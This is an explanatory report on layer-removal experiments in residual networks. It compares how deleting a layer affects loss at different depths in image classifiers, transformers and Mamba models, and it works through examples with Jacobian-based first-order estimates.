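# Why removing a layer from a residual network hurts more at some depths than at others

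## What it means to remove a layer from a residual network

In a residual network, each layer adds its output to a running sum, whereas a layer in an ordinary network passes on its output alone. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, are residual networks, and so are many image classifiers. This design lets an engineer delete a layer from a trained network without retraining it, and the remaining layers will still run and often still give good answers. How much the deletion hurts depends heavily on the layer's position. In many transformers, removing the first layer does by far the most damage, while many later layers can be removed with little effect.

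### The block and the running sum

Each layer of a neural network takes in a vector (a list of numbers), multiplies it by learned weights, applies a simple nonlinear function and passes the result to the next layer. Adding layers can make a network less accurate, even though an extra layer could learn to copy its input and so do no harm. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, found that a plain 34-layer network had an error rate of 28.54% on the ImageNet photograph collection, compared with 27.94% for an 18-layer one. The deeper network also did worse on the training images, which rules out overfitting as the cause. They then had the layers compute only a correction to the input, which was added back to the input afterwards. With that change, the 34-layer network's error fell to 25.03%.

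In the notation that suits removal experiments, the residual block is

h_l = h_(l-1) + f_l(h_(l-1)).

Here h_(l-1) is the vector that arrives at layer l, and f_l is everything the layer computes. The vector v_l = f_l(h_(l-1)) is the layer's contribution, and the route by which h_(l-1) travels around f_l unchanged is the skip connection. The addition requires v_l and h_(l-1) to have the same length. (Image networks break this rule at a few points where they shrink the picture, and there a projection usually replaces the plain skip.)

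Applying the equation repeatedly gives h_L = h_0 + v_1 + v_2 + ... + v_L for a network of L layers. In *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2016) contrasted this sum with the output of a plain network, which is essentially a long product of matrices. The sum is exact only if nothing else changes the skip route, so their follow-up design moved the nonlinear step that used to follow each addition into f_l. In another experiment, they halved both the skip and the layer's output at every block of a 110-layer network, and its test error on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, rose from 6.61% to 12.35%.

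With identity skip connections, every layer's contribution enters the final sum with a weight of one, whatever its depth. If removing a layer hurts more at some depths than at others, the difference must come from what the contributions contain and from each f_l taking as its input everything added before it.

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) named the running sum in a transformer the residual stream. Each token (a word or piece of a word) has its own vector in the stream. A transformer layer has two parts. Attention moves information between tokens, and then an MLP, a small network, works on each token separately. Each part adds its output to the stream, so v_l is the sum of the two outputs. Removing a whole layer removes both additions at every token.

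Transformers also contain normalisation steps, which rescale a vector to a standard size. The original transformer used post-norm, which normalises the sum after each addition. Everett (2026), in *Transforming Rank*, describes pre-norm as the canonical choice today. In pre-norm, each layer normalises its input before computing, and the normalised version never goes back into the stream. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) attributes the switch to exploding gradients, which made post-norm training unstable. Under pre-norm, the block equation holds as written, with the normalisation counted as part of f_l, and the stream stays unnormalised from the first layer to the last. The proof in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (2026) relies on this property. One more normalisation follows the final layer. A recent variant called Peri-LN, which *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization*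 (2025) analyses, normalises each part's output as well as its input, but the stream is still a plain sum. This is not true of post-norm, where the normalisation still rescales whatever is left after a contribution is removed.

### Deleting one contribution

To remove layer l, an experimenter takes the trained network and replaces h_l = h_(l-1) + f_l(h_(l-1)) with h_l = h_(l-1). The skip connection and the weights of all the other layers stay the same. This sets the layer's contribution, v_l, to zero, though some experiments substitute an average contribution or some other value. The later layers then receive a changed stream, so their contributions change too. The operation is also called ablation or bypassing. Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016) did this to image classifiers in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*.

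The damage is measured by the loss, the number that training reduces. For a language model, the loss is usually the average negative log probability of the correct next token. Removal cost is the loss after removal minus the loss before. Abbes, Islah and colleagues (2026) call the same quantity Necessity in *What Does Layer-Importance Reveal About Transformers and State-Space Models?* The depth profile is removal cost plotted against layer index. Papers often divide the profile by its total so that the values sum to one, which makes networks of different sizes easier to compare but hides the total damage. Many papers also number layers from zero, so their "layer 0" is layer 1 in the notation above.

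A network with one number in its stream and three layers is small enough to work by hand. Let the input be h_0 = 1 and the layers be

f_1(h) = h, f_2(h) = h²/4, f_3(h) = h − 2.

The correct answer is 5, and the loss is the squared error (h_3 − 5)². In the intact network, layer 1 adds 1, giving h_1 = 2. Layer 2 adds 2²/4 = 1, giving h_2 = 3. Layer 3 adds 3 − 2 = 1, so the output h_3 is 4 and the loss is 1.

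If we remove layer 2, the stream stays at 2 instead of rising to 3. Layer 3 then receives 2 and adds 2 − 2 = 0, so the output is 2. The loss rises by 8, from 1 to 9. Layer 2 added only 1, but the output falls by 2 because layer 3 also stops adding its own 1.

| Layer removed | h_1 | h_2 | h_3 | Loss | Removal cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 | – |
| 1 | 1 | 1.25 | 0.5 | 20.25 | 19.25 |
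| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 9 | 8 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |

Scaled to sum to one, the depth profile is about 0.64, 0.26 and 0.10. It looks a bit like a transformer's only because of the functions chosen. If we replace layer 3 with f_3(h) = 4 − h, each layer of the intact network still adds 1 and the output is still 4. But layer 3 now makes up any shortfall in its input, so removing layer 1 or layer 2 doesn't change the output, while removing layer 3 still lowers it to 3. The profile becomes 0, 0 and 1, even though layers 1 and 2 are the same as before.

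Removing a layer can also lower the loss. If the correct answer in the original example were 3, deleting layer 3 would change the output from 4 to 3 and reduce the loss from 1 to 0. This isn't surprising on a single example, so experimenters average over many.

Removing a layer measures how much an already trained network depends on it. A network trained from the start with one layer fewer might do almost as well as the full one, even if removing that layer after training would ruin the full network's performance.

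### Why a plain network breaks

Veit and colleagues also deleted single layers from a VGG network, an older image classifier without skip connections. They gave it 15 layers of equal width, so that any layer could take the output of any other as input. Deleting any one layer reduced the network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to chance. In a residual network of 54 blocks, deleting a single block usually made no noticeable difference. The only exceptions were the blocks that shrink the image, whose deletion had a modest effect.

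An example with one multiplication per layer shows most of the reason why removing a layer does less damage to a residual network than to a plain one. With weights of 0.2, −0.1 and 0.3, a plain network multiplies its input by −0.006. Removing the middle layer changes this to 0.06, which is ten times too large and has the wrong sign. A residual network adds each layer's input to its output, so the same weights multiply the input by 1.2, 0.9 and 1.3, which gives 1.404. Removing the middle layer changes this to 1.56, an error of about 11%. The error is smaller because the residual layer makes only a small adjustment to a value that the skip connection carries forward anyway.

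Veit and colleagues describe a residual network as a collection of paths. At each block a signal can go through f_l or around it, so a network of n blocks has 2^n paths from input to output. Deleting one block removes half of these paths and leaves the rest valid. A plain network has only one path, which goes through every layer, so deleting any layer breaks it.

Viewing a residual network as a collection of paths has two limits. First, the output can change greatly even though some paths survive a removal. A residual network of three linear layers with weights 2, −3 and 0.5 multiplies its input by −9, but by +4.5 once the middle layer is removed. The skip connection protects the output only when the removed layer's contribution was modest relative to the residual stream. Second, removing any layer closes exactly half the paths, so counting paths can explain why residual networks survive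 removal but not why removing some layers hurts so much more than removing others.

### Gradients and Jacobians

Most explanations of the depth profile use derivatives, which measure how fast an output changes when an input changes slightly. Suppose the loss is x²y. At x = 1 and y = 2, the loss is 2, its derivative with respect to x is 2xy = 4, and its derivative with respect to y is x² = 1. The pair of derivatives, (4, 1), is the gradient. If x and y both increase by 0.1, the gradient gives an estimate of 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5 for the increase in loss, while the actual increase is 0.541.

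A layer has many outputs, each with its own gradient. The Jacobian is the table whose rows are these gradients. For example, if a layer turns (x, y) into (xy, x + y²), its output at (1, 2) is (2, 5), and its Jacobian there has the rows (2, 1) and (1, 4). If both inputs increase by 0.1, the Jacobian predicts an output change of (0.3, 0.5), and the true change is (0.31, 0.51). If both increase by 1, it predicts (3, 5), and the true change is (4, 6).

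Linearising a network at an input means replacing it with the straight-line approximation given by its derivatives there, so doubling a change exactly doubles its predicted effect. Removing layer l is a large change for such an approximation, because it takes away all of v_l at once.

Suppose a layer's Jacobian has the rows (2, 1) and (1, 4). In a residual block, the layer's input is added to its output, so the block's Jacobian has the rows (3, 1) and (1, 5). In general, the Jacobian of block l is I + J_l, where J_l is the Jacobian of the block's layer f_l and the identity matrix I comes from the skip connection. Everett writes the derivative of the whole network as a product of these factors, one for each block. In a plain network, the factors are just the J_l. Multiplying out the residual product gives a sum with one term for every path through the network. Treating the network as a sum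 over paths is therefore exact for derivatives but looser for the network's output, because a nonlinear layer applied to a sum does not split into a separate term for each path.

### Other meanings of "importance"

Papers call a layer important for several reasons, and some of them have little to do with removal cost.

The size of a layer's contribution, meaning the length of the vector v_l, is the quantity most easily confused with the increase in loss from removing the layer. In the worked example, all three contributions had size 1, but removing them increased the loss by 19.25, 8 and 3. Removing a large contribution can also have little effect, either because it points in a direction that barely changes the loss or because later layers make up for its absence.

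Another common score is the gradient of the loss with respect to a layer's weights, which training uses to adjust them. It measures the effect of small changes to the weights, and a layer that is already well trained may need little further adjustment. If the correct answer in the worked example is 4, the intact network's loss is zero, so no adjustment can improve it and the weight gradient is zero in every layer. Removing each layer in turn still raises the loss by 12.25, 4 and 1. In a real model the gradients on individual examples do not vanish, and Abbes and colleagues averaged their sizes to score each layer. Across transformers, the ranking of layers by this score had an average correlation of +0.47 with the ranking by how much removing each layer raised the loss (on a scale where 1 is the same order and −1 the reverse). The two rankings are related, but not closely enough for one score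 to replace the other.

Fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model to a new task, changes some layers more than others. Abbes and colleagues measured these changes mainly with LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights and trains small additions to them. In the eight transformers they tested with up to 14 billion parameters, the layers that changed most tended to be the ones whose removal hurt least. The correlation averaged −0.39 and ranged from −0.74 in Llama-3.2-1B to −0.06 in Qwen3-14B. It was also negative in all eight models when they fine-tuned all the weights without LoRA. The relation nearly disappeared in two larger transformers, of 32 and 70 billion parameters, and was positive in four Mamba models, which use a recurrent computation instead of attention.

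Abbes and colleagues compare the weight gradient to a tangent, the fine-tuning change to a chord and removal to a jump. The three would agree if the loss were a perfectly even bowl in every layer's weights, but there is no reason to expect that of a trained transformer. One of their models, Zamba2-2.7B, has nine blocks that contain attention and 45 Mamba blocks. The nine attention blocks accounted for 36.3% of the LoRA change but only 10.4% of the damage from removal.

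## Where removal hurts: the measured profiles

The depth profile depends on the kind of network. In residual image classifiers it is nearly flat, with a few peaks. In transformers, removing the first layer usually hurts performance far more than removing any other, and in Mamba models the layers that hurt most to remove are towards both ends. Layer numbers from here on start at zero, as in the papers.

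### Image classifiers

In 2016, a year before the transformer was introduced, Veit and colleagues deleted blocks from a 110-layer residual network with 54 blocks. Test error rose noticeably only when they deleted a downsampling block, which shrinks the image. In a 200-layer network with 66 blocks trained on ImageNet, deleting a downsampling block also hurt more than deleting other blocks. The damage tended to be greater than in the 110-layer network.

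Test error depends only on whether the network's top answer is right. If removing a layer lowers the probability of the correct class from 0.99 to 0.60, the error does not change, but the loss on that image rises from 0.01 to 0.51. Test error can therefore be similar whichever layer is removed, even when the loss varies with depth.

Veit and colleagues also deleted random groups of blocks. The error rose smoothly with the number deleted, from about 6% in the intact network to about 20% with 10 of the 54 blocks gone, though they call this a slight drop in performance. With 20 blocks gone, the drop was severe. Shuffling the order of the blocks also raised the error smoothly. They then trained a network with stochastic depth, a method that skips random blocks during training, and deleted single blocks from it. This network coped only slightly better, mainly at the downsampling blocks, so most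 of the tolerance was present without such training.

Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2019), in *Are All Layers Created Equal?*, found a similar pattern by another method. They took a trained network and reset one layer's weights to their values before training. Unlike a removed layer, a reset layer still adds something to the stream. The sensitive layers were near the input in plain networks, but in residual networks they were spread over the whole depth, at the first block of each stage (a run of blocks that work at one image size). On ImageNet, which is harder than CIFAR-10, many other blocks became sensitive too, especially in the smaller networks. Resetting a block other than the first of its stage raised the ImageNet error of a 50-layer network from 34.74% to 38.54% on average, but that of a 152-layer network only from 31.74% to 32.42%.

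They also trained networks without those other blocks, which left one block per stage. The error on CIFAR-10 was 9.23%, compared with about 8.5% for the full networks. On ImageNet it was 41.50%, compared with 31.74% to 34.74%. Most of the blocks were therefore nearly unnecessary on CIFAR-10. The flat profile that Veit and colleagues found there may be due as much to the easy task as to the residual design.

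### The first layer of a transformer

*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports the same deletion experiment on transformers. Only the first layer was crucial. Removing any other layer barely raised perplexity, which is the exponential of the loss (a loss of 3 is a perplexity of about 20). The paper adds that Veit and colleagues also found the first layer exceptionally important in image classifiers, but the text of Veit and colleagues' paper singles out the downsampling blocks.

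Zhang, Dong and Kawaguchi (2024), in *Investigating Layer Importance in Large Language Models*, removed attention and MLP parts separately. They tested the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 3 and Mixtral 8x7B, whose MLPs each consist of eight alternative "experts". Across six question-answering datasets, removing any one of three early parts often reduced accuracy to the level of guessing, while removing any other part had little effect. In the smaller Llama, the three parts were the attention of layer 0 and the MLPs of layers 0 and 1. In the larger one, they were the attention and MLP of layer 0 and the MLP of layer 3.

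Removing a single part can understate its importance if another part can compensate for the loss. Shapley values allow for this by averaging a part's effect over many cases in which other parts are already missing. The Shapley estimates covered groups of up to four neighbouring parts. The top three parts accounted for 29.1% of the total in the 8-billion-parameter model and 37.0% in the 70-billion-parameter model, though three parts are less than 5% of the smaller model's 64. The concentration near the input is therefore not just a result of removing one part at a time.

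Abbes and colleagues made the broadest comparison in September 2026. They measured the damage from removing each layer on ten tasks: two of writing code, one of school mathematics, two of reading passages or long documents, and five sets of multiple-choice questions. The main set of models has ten transformers, from Alibaba's Qwen3 and Meta's Llama families, and four Mamba models. The table gives the first layer's share of the total damage. The last column divides that share by the share the layer would have if removing any layer did equal damage.

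| Model | Layers | First layer's share | Multiple of an equal share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 28 | 0.89 | 25 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 28 | 0.94 | 26 |
| Qwen3-4B | 36 | 0.61 | 22 |
| Qwen3-8B | 36 | 0.60 | 22 |
| Qwen3-14B | 40 | 0.60 | 24 |
| Qwen3-32B | 64 | 0.60 | 38 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16 | 0.32 | 5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 28 | 0.49 | 14 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 0.54 | 17 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 80 | 0.61 | 49 |
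| Mamba-130m | 24 | 0.30 | 7 |
| Mamba-370m | 48 | 0.29 | 14 |
| Mamba-790m | 48 | 0.09 | 4 |
| Mamba-2.8B | 64 | 0.07 | 4 |

The share averages 0.62 in the transformers and 0.19 in the Mamba models. Model size has no consistent effect on the share in transformers. It rises with size in the Llama models, but in Qwen3 it falls from near 0.9 in the smallest model to about 0.60 at 4 billion parameters and above.

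The profiles also look similar across tasks. Abbes and colleagues compared them by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two profiles have the same shape. In nine of the ten transformers, even the least similar pair of tasks scored above 0.92. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because all the profiles share one very large entry, which pushes the cosine close to 1 however much the other layers vary.

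Shares can also mislead because the increases in loss from removing layers one at a time need not add up to the increase from removing them together. *Accordion* (2026) tested a language model that runs some of its layers twice. Removing the second runs one at a time raised the loss by a total of 53.30 thousandths of a nat per token (a nat is the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural), but removing them all together raised it by only 13.38. The 0.60 for Qwen3-8B therefore compares the first layer with the other layers removed singly, and does not mean that the first layer contributes 60% of what the model's layers achieve together.

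### The rest of the transformer

Removing a typical layer does little damage in other models. *Structural Sensitivity in Compressed Transformers* (2026) tested removing 31 of LLaMA-2-7B's 32 layers, one at a time. For 21 of them, perplexity rose by less than 0.5, and the smallest rise was 0.22, for layer 12. *No Free Swap* (2026) reports that removing layer 5, 13 or 15 from GPT-2 Medium raised perplexity by 5.1%, 6.5% or 5.4% respectively, and that removing two layers raised it by 11.8%. The paper calls this faster than linear growth, though it is close to the sum of two single-layer increases.

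Neither result supports a simple rule that removing later layers hurts less. In LLaMA-2-7B, the layer whose removal does the least damage is in the first half of the network. Removing any one of the three GPT-2 layers does about the same damage, despite a gap of ten layers between the first and the last. (These layers came from a search for interchangeable layers, so they may be more alike than most.) Removing layers from the end of the network can also do a lot of damage. In the *Structural Sensitivity* experiments, it raised perplexity to 62 in a Mistral model and 2,467 in a Qwen model.

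Attention and MLPs need not matter most at the same depths. Abbes and colleagues removed the two parts separately in two models and ranked the layers by how much each removal hurt. In Llama-3.1-8B the two rankings had a correlation of +0.43, and the six layers where removing attention hurt most overlapped by 67% with the six where removing the MLP hurt most. In Qwen3-8B the correlation was −0.03 and the overlap 27%, not far above the 17% expected by chance. A profile for whole layers can therefore combine two quite different profiles. In Qwen3-8B, removing a layer may hurt because of its attention while its MLP hardly matters, or the other way round.

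### Mamba and a hybrid

In Mamba models, whose recurrent layers also write to a residual stream, the layers whose removal hurts most are mainly at the two ends. Abbes and colleagues studied two 48-layer models and typically found these to be layers 0, 1, 34, 46 and 47 in Mamba-790m, and layers 0, 39, 45, 46 and 47 in Mamba-370m.

*Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (Ensign and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) had already found that layer 39 was important. It tested Mamba-370m on short texts about several people that stop just before the name of the person who receives something. Of the probability the intact model assigned to four candidate names, 83% went to the correct one. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso then set each layer's contribution to zero in turn, and found that the model could not do the task without layers 0 and 39. When they instead removed layers cumulatively,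 each time choosing the one whose removal did the least harm, they could remove about half with little loss of accuracy. The same was true of GPT-2 Small, a transformer.

Two teams using different tasks and measures found that removing the same layer, more than three-quarters of the way through the model, does a lot of damage. A measurement error or an odd choice of task is therefore unlikely to explain the result.

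Zamba2-2.7B, a hybrid of attention and Mamba blocks, allows a comparison of the two types within one model. Its nine attention blocks account for 10.4% of the total damage from removal, or about 1.2% each, compared with 2.0% for an average Mamba block. The difference may come partly from position. The attention blocks are spaced through the network and the blocks at both ends are Mamba blocks, so any extra damage from removing the first or last block counts towards the Mamba total. The result also comes from a single model with one ratio of attention to Mamba blocks.

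### What the layer-0 control tests

Since the first layer dominates the transformer profiles, Abbes and colleagues dropped layer 0 and recomputed their main result, the negative correlation between the damage from removing a layer and the change during fine-tuning. In the eight transformers of up to 14 billion parameters, the average correlation weakened from −0.39 to −0.35, but the correlation stayed negative in every model. In Qwen3-14B it became slightly stronger, going from −0.06 to −0.10. The first layer is therefore not the only source of the negative correlation. In the Mamba models, the correlation stayed at +0.24.

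The control does not test whether the damage from removing a layer keeps falling with depth after the first layer, because it compares that damage with fine-tuning change rather than with depth. Even if fine-tuning change grew steadily with depth, a correlation of this size would be weak evidence about the shape of the profile. For example, suppose five successive layers have fine-tuning changes of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and the damage from removing each is 4, 2, 5, 1 and 3. The rank correlation is −0.3, but the damage alternately falls and rises with depth and is greatest at the third layer.

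Their list of the costliest layers is more direct evidence, and it looks scattered.

| Model | Layers | Typical costliest layers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 36 | 0, 7, 11–13, 24 |
| Qwen3-14B | 40 | 0, 6, 8, 17, 29, 30 |
| Qwen3-32B | 64 | 0, 1, 6, 45–48, 63 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 0, 1, 2, 7, 14, 31 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 80 | 0, 13–19, 35, 73 |

Layer 0 is on the list every time, and the other layers vary with the task. Abbes and colleagues describe the profile as a sharp spike at layer 0 followed by mostly small values and some bumps. Of the five models, Llama-3.1-8B comes closest to a decline with depth, since its first three layers are all on the list, but its last layer is too.

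### A map in which layer 0 costs nothing

One published profile seems to contradict all this. Wietrzykowski (2026), in *Anatomical Heterogeneity in Transformer Language Models*, tested all 30 layers of SmolLM2-135M, a small transformer. The intact model had a perplexity of 22.60 on ten English sentences. Altering layer 0 changed perplexity by 0.0%, while altering layer 1 raised it by 2,737% and layer 11 by 63,419%. For most of the other layers, the increase was below 30%, and altering layer 17 lowered perplexity by 0.6%.

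Wietrzykowski, however, replaced each layer's weights with the average of the weights of the layers before and after it, rather than removing the layer. This formula does not apply to layers 0 and 29, the first and last, because each has only one neighbor. They are the only layers with a value of exactly 0.0 in the map, most likely because the code left them unchanged.

A second experiment in the same paper supports this reading. Wietrzykowski added random noise to the weights of 13 layers, one layer at a time. The noise had half the spread of the weights. The noise percentages below are calculated from the perplexities he reports.

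| Layer | Change in perplexity, averaged weights | Change in perplexity, noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0% | +71% |
| 1 | +2,737% | +142% |
| 8 | +2,396% | +158% |
| 10 | +9,871% | +160% |
| 11 | +63,419% | +19,030% |
| 17 | −0.6% | −18% |
| 27 | +135% | +23% |
| 29 | 0.0% | +5,604% |

Under noise, layer 0 is clearly sensitive and layer 29 is the second most sensitive of those tested, though the map labels both redundant. The huge values for layers 1, 8 and 10 become moderate. Layer 11 is extreme under both methods, which makes it a good candidate for a critical layer in the middle of the network.

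Averaging can exaggerate the harm of removing a layer because an averaged layer still adds to the stream the output of a function that training never produced, whereas a deleted layer adds nothing. How far that function is from the original depends on how similar neighbouring layers are, and one of Wietrzykowski's measurements suggests that they are hardly similar. He found that the change in weights from one layer to the next had a correlation of about −0.50 with the following change, in all seven weight matrices. Unrelated weights would give the same figure, though he takes it as a sign that layers compensate for one another. If the weights of three successive layers are independent with variance 1, the two changes each have variance 2 and share only the middle layer, which enters them with opposite signs. Their covariance is therefore −1, and their correlation is −0.5.

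In the paper's closest test to a real removal, Wietrzykowski zeroed the weights of all nine layers that the map labels redundant, including layers 0 and 29, so that they contributed nothing. Perplexity rose from 22.6 to about 15.5 million. The nine layers are therefore not jointly dispensable, but the test doesn't show how much of the damage came from layer 0. SmolLM2's first layer still needs to be removed on its own. Until then, the map is no reason to doubt the spike that the other transformers show.

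Each layer's share of the damage also depends on the units. Layer 11 accounts for 79% of the rise in perplexity summed over all layers. When perplexity is converted to loss by taking logarithms, its share is only about 25%, with layer 10 at 18% and layers 1 and 8 at around 12% each. Perplexity makes the most damaging removals look far more exceptional than loss does, so the perplexity shares are not comparable with those of Abbes and colleagues.

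### Spike, decline and isolated layers

"Early layers matter more" is a common summary of results like these, but it can describe at least three different patterns. Removing the first layer may do far more damage than removing any other, with the rest about equal. The damage may fall gradually from the first layer to the last. Or a single layer may be critical and happen to lie in the first half. One statistic can easily hide the difference, as three invented eight-layer networks show.

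| Pattern | Removal costs, first layer to last | Share of first four layers | Same share with the first layer left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spike at the first layer | 10, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.76 | 0.43 |
| Gradual decline | 8, 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| Isolated critical layer | 1, 1, 10, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.76 | 0.75 |

In all three profiles, the first half of the network accounts for about three-quarters of the damage from removing layers. Excluding the first layer shows which profile has a spike there, because the first half's share of the remaining damage drops to 0.43, the share that three of seven equal layers would have. Telling the other two apart requires the full profile.

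For transformers, the spike has by far the best support. Separate studies have found it in several model families, after removing whole layers or individual parts of them, and when measuring loss, accuracy or perplexity.

Some models also have isolated critical layers, but their positions differ between models. Layer 39 of Mamba-370m is the best-supported example because two teams found it. The MLP of layer 3 in the larger Llama 3 is another, and layer 11 of SmolLM2 probably is too. The downsampling blocks of image classifiers are also examples, but the network's design determines their positions.

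There is much less evidence for a gradual decline. The scatter may hide a weak downward trend, and the layer-0 control would be compatible with one, but none of these profiles shows it clearly.

Even a steep, steady decline with depth cannot produce the spike at the first layer (layer 0). Suppose removing each layer did a fixed fraction of the damage done by removing the one before it. For the first layer to account for 0.60 of the total damage, as it does in Qwen3-14B, that fraction would have to be 0.4. The second layer would then account for 0.24, the third for about 0.10 and the seventh for about 0.002. In the measured profile, layers 1 to 5 are typically not among the most damaging to remove, while layers 29 and 30 are. Whatever makes removing the first layer so damaging must distinguish it from the second, and having one more layer after it is too small a difference.

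## First explanation: early contributions pass through more layers

In a 36-layer transformer, the first layer's contribution to the residual stream is part of the input to all 35 later layers, while the last layer's contribution goes straight to the output. Removing an early layer therefore changes the input to many later layers, each of which can amplify the change. According to this explanation, this is why removing early layers hurts more.

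Calculus turns the idea into a formula with an estimate for every layer. (The formulas number the layers from 1 to L. Layer numbers from experiments still start at zero.)

### From a removed layer to a change in loss

Removing layer l takes v_l out of the stream, so the stream just after layer l changes by −v_l. The skip connection of layer l+1 carries this change forward as it is. Layer l+1 also computes its own contribution from the changed stream, and for a small change that contribution shifts by about −J_(l+1) v_l. The stream after layer l+1 therefore changes by about −(I + J_(l+1)) v_l. Every later layer multiplies the change by a factor of the same kind, so the final stream changes by about −P_l v_l, where

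P_l = (I + J_L) ... (I + J_(l+2))(I + J_(l+1)).

This is the downstream product, and its rightmost factor acts first. No layers follow the last one, so P_L is just I.

Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the final stream. (The final normalisation and the step that turns the stream into word probabilities count as part of the loss here.) The loss changes by about the inner product of g with the change in the stream, which means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. This gives the first-order estimate:

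removal cost of layer l ≈ −g · (P_l v_l).

The three-layer network from the start of the report illustrates this. Its layers were f_1(h) = h, f_2(h) = h²/4 and f_3(h) = h − 2, its output was 4 and the correct answer was 5. The loss is (h_3 − 5)², so g = 2 × (4 − 5) = −2. Layers 2 and 3 both have a derivative of 1 at the values they receive, so each doubles any small change that reaches it.

| Layer removed | v_l | P_l | First-order estimate | Actual removal cost |
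|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 8 | 19.25 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The estimates are too low, but they rank the layers correctly. All three contributions have size 1, so the ranking comes entirely from P_l, as the explanation requires. The ranking does not hold in the other version of the network, in which f_3(h) = 4 − h. Layer 3 then has a derivative of −1, so its factor is 1 − 1 = 0 and the estimates for layers 1 and 2 are both zero, which matches the actual effects of removing those layers. Layer 1's contribution still passes through more layers than any other, but layer 3 cancels the change.

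Abbes and colleagues omit the minus sign from the formula in both their main text and the supporting theorem. Their definition of removal cost requires it, and their proof sketch correctly states that removing the layer changes the stream by −v_l. Without the minus sign, the estimates in the table would be −8, −4 and −2, so removing any of the three useful layers would seem to improve the network.

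### The same estimate from one backward pass

The downstream product can act on the gradient instead of on the contribution. Let g_l be the gradient of the loss with respect to the stream just after layer l. By the chain rule, g_l equals the transpose of P_l times g, so

g · (P_l v_l) = g_l · v_l.

The estimate is therefore minus the gradient at layer l, g_l, times the layer's contribution. In the example, g_l is −8, −4 and −2 from the first layer to the last. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients during training, produces g_l for every layer in one backward pass, so an experimenter can estimate the effect of removing each layer without running the network again for each one.

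This form also separates three things that can make a layer's estimate large: a long g_l, a long v_l and a small angle between g_l and −v_l. Passing through more layers affects only g_l, so a gradient that grew steadily towards the input would support the explanation. The first layer's estimate could also be large without any amplification if its v_l were unusually long.

The estimate is less informative for a well-trained network. If the correct answer in the example were 4, the intact network would be exactly right, so g and all three estimates would be zero, even though removing any layer would still raise the loss.

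Averaging over many inputs doesn't fully avoid the problem. An MLP's last step is to multiply by a weight matrix. Scaling that matrix scales v_l, and the average of g_l · v_l is the rate at which the average loss changes with that scale. Training adjusts the matrix to bring this rate towards zero. In a fully trained network, the first-order estimate for removing an MLP would therefore average close to zero, and the increase in loss from removing it would come from the higher-order terms that the estimate leaves out.

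This is consistent with another formula in the same paper, in which Abbes and colleagues expand the loss in a layer's weights and keep a second-order term for the curvature of the loss. They expect this term to dominate when the weights are large and lie along strongly curved directions, but their argument about depth uses only the first-order formula. Real models rarely train until the rate of change is exactly zero, so finding out how much of the removal cost the first-order estimate captures requires measurement.

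### Why counting paths does not measure the effect

Suppose two layers follow the removed one, with Jacobians J_1 and J_2. Multiplying out the downstream product gives

(I + J_2)(I + J_1) = I + J_1 + J_2 + J_2 J_1.

Each term represents a path from the removed layer to the output. I is the path that skips both later layers, J_1 and J_2 are the paths through one of them, and J_2 J_1 is the path through both. With L − l later layers, there are 2^(L−l) paths. The first layer of a 36-layer network has 2^35 paths, about 34 billion, while the last layer has one.

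A layer's influence depends on the Jacobians of the layers after it as well as on the number of paths, so the first layer's 34 billion paths do not give it 34 billion times as much influence. Suppose that each of the 35 later layers has a Jacobian of 0.1 times the identity. The downstream product then multiplies a change in the first layer's output by 1.1^35, or about 28. With −0.1 instead, it multiplies the change by 0.9^35, or about 0.025, although the number of paths is the same. Most paths contribute little even when all of them change the output in the same direction. In the 0.1 network, paths through seven or fewer layers make up less than 0.03% of the total but supply about 99% of the effect.

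Counting only the paths that leave a layer also favors early layers by construction. A late layer has few paths out but many paths in, so removing any single layer eliminates half of the paths from input to output, regardless of its depth. Depth also makes no difference to the share of paths lost at a given path length. By a formula in Veit and colleagues' paper, deleting any one of 54 blocks removes 10/54, or about 19%, of the paths that go through exactly ten blocks.

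Veit and colleagues also measured how much gradient the paths carry. In a trained image classifier with 54 blocks, they picked random sets of blocks of a chosen size. During the backward pass, they sent the gradient only through the layers of the chosen blocks and only through the skip connections of the rest, so the gradient that reached the input had followed a single path. They took 1,000 measurements for each path length, meaning the number of chosen blocks, and found that the gradient shrank roughly exponentially as the path got longer.

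More than 95% of the paths go through 19 to 35 blocks, but each carries very little gradient. Veit and colleagues multiplied the number of paths of each length by their average gradient and concluded that almost all of the gradient comes from paths through 5 to 17 blocks, which make up 0.45% of all paths. They then trained a new network with only 23 randomly chosen blocks active at each step, so that it mostly used paths of about these lengths. Its error was 5.96%, compared with 6.10% for the full network, a difference that was not statistically significant.

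The multiplication treats the gradients from all the paths as if they pointed in the same direction. As a rough calculation, suppose each block on a path cut the gradient to a quarter. Paths through 5 to 17 blocks would then account for about 97% of the total, in line with the published range. If all the paths' gradients pointed the same way, the gradient at the input would be 1.25^54, or about 170,000, times the gradient at the output. If their directions were unrelated, so that the squares of their lengths added, it would be only about five times as large. The average size of a path's gradient is therefore a poor guide to the size of the sum, and the harm from removing a layer depends on the sum.

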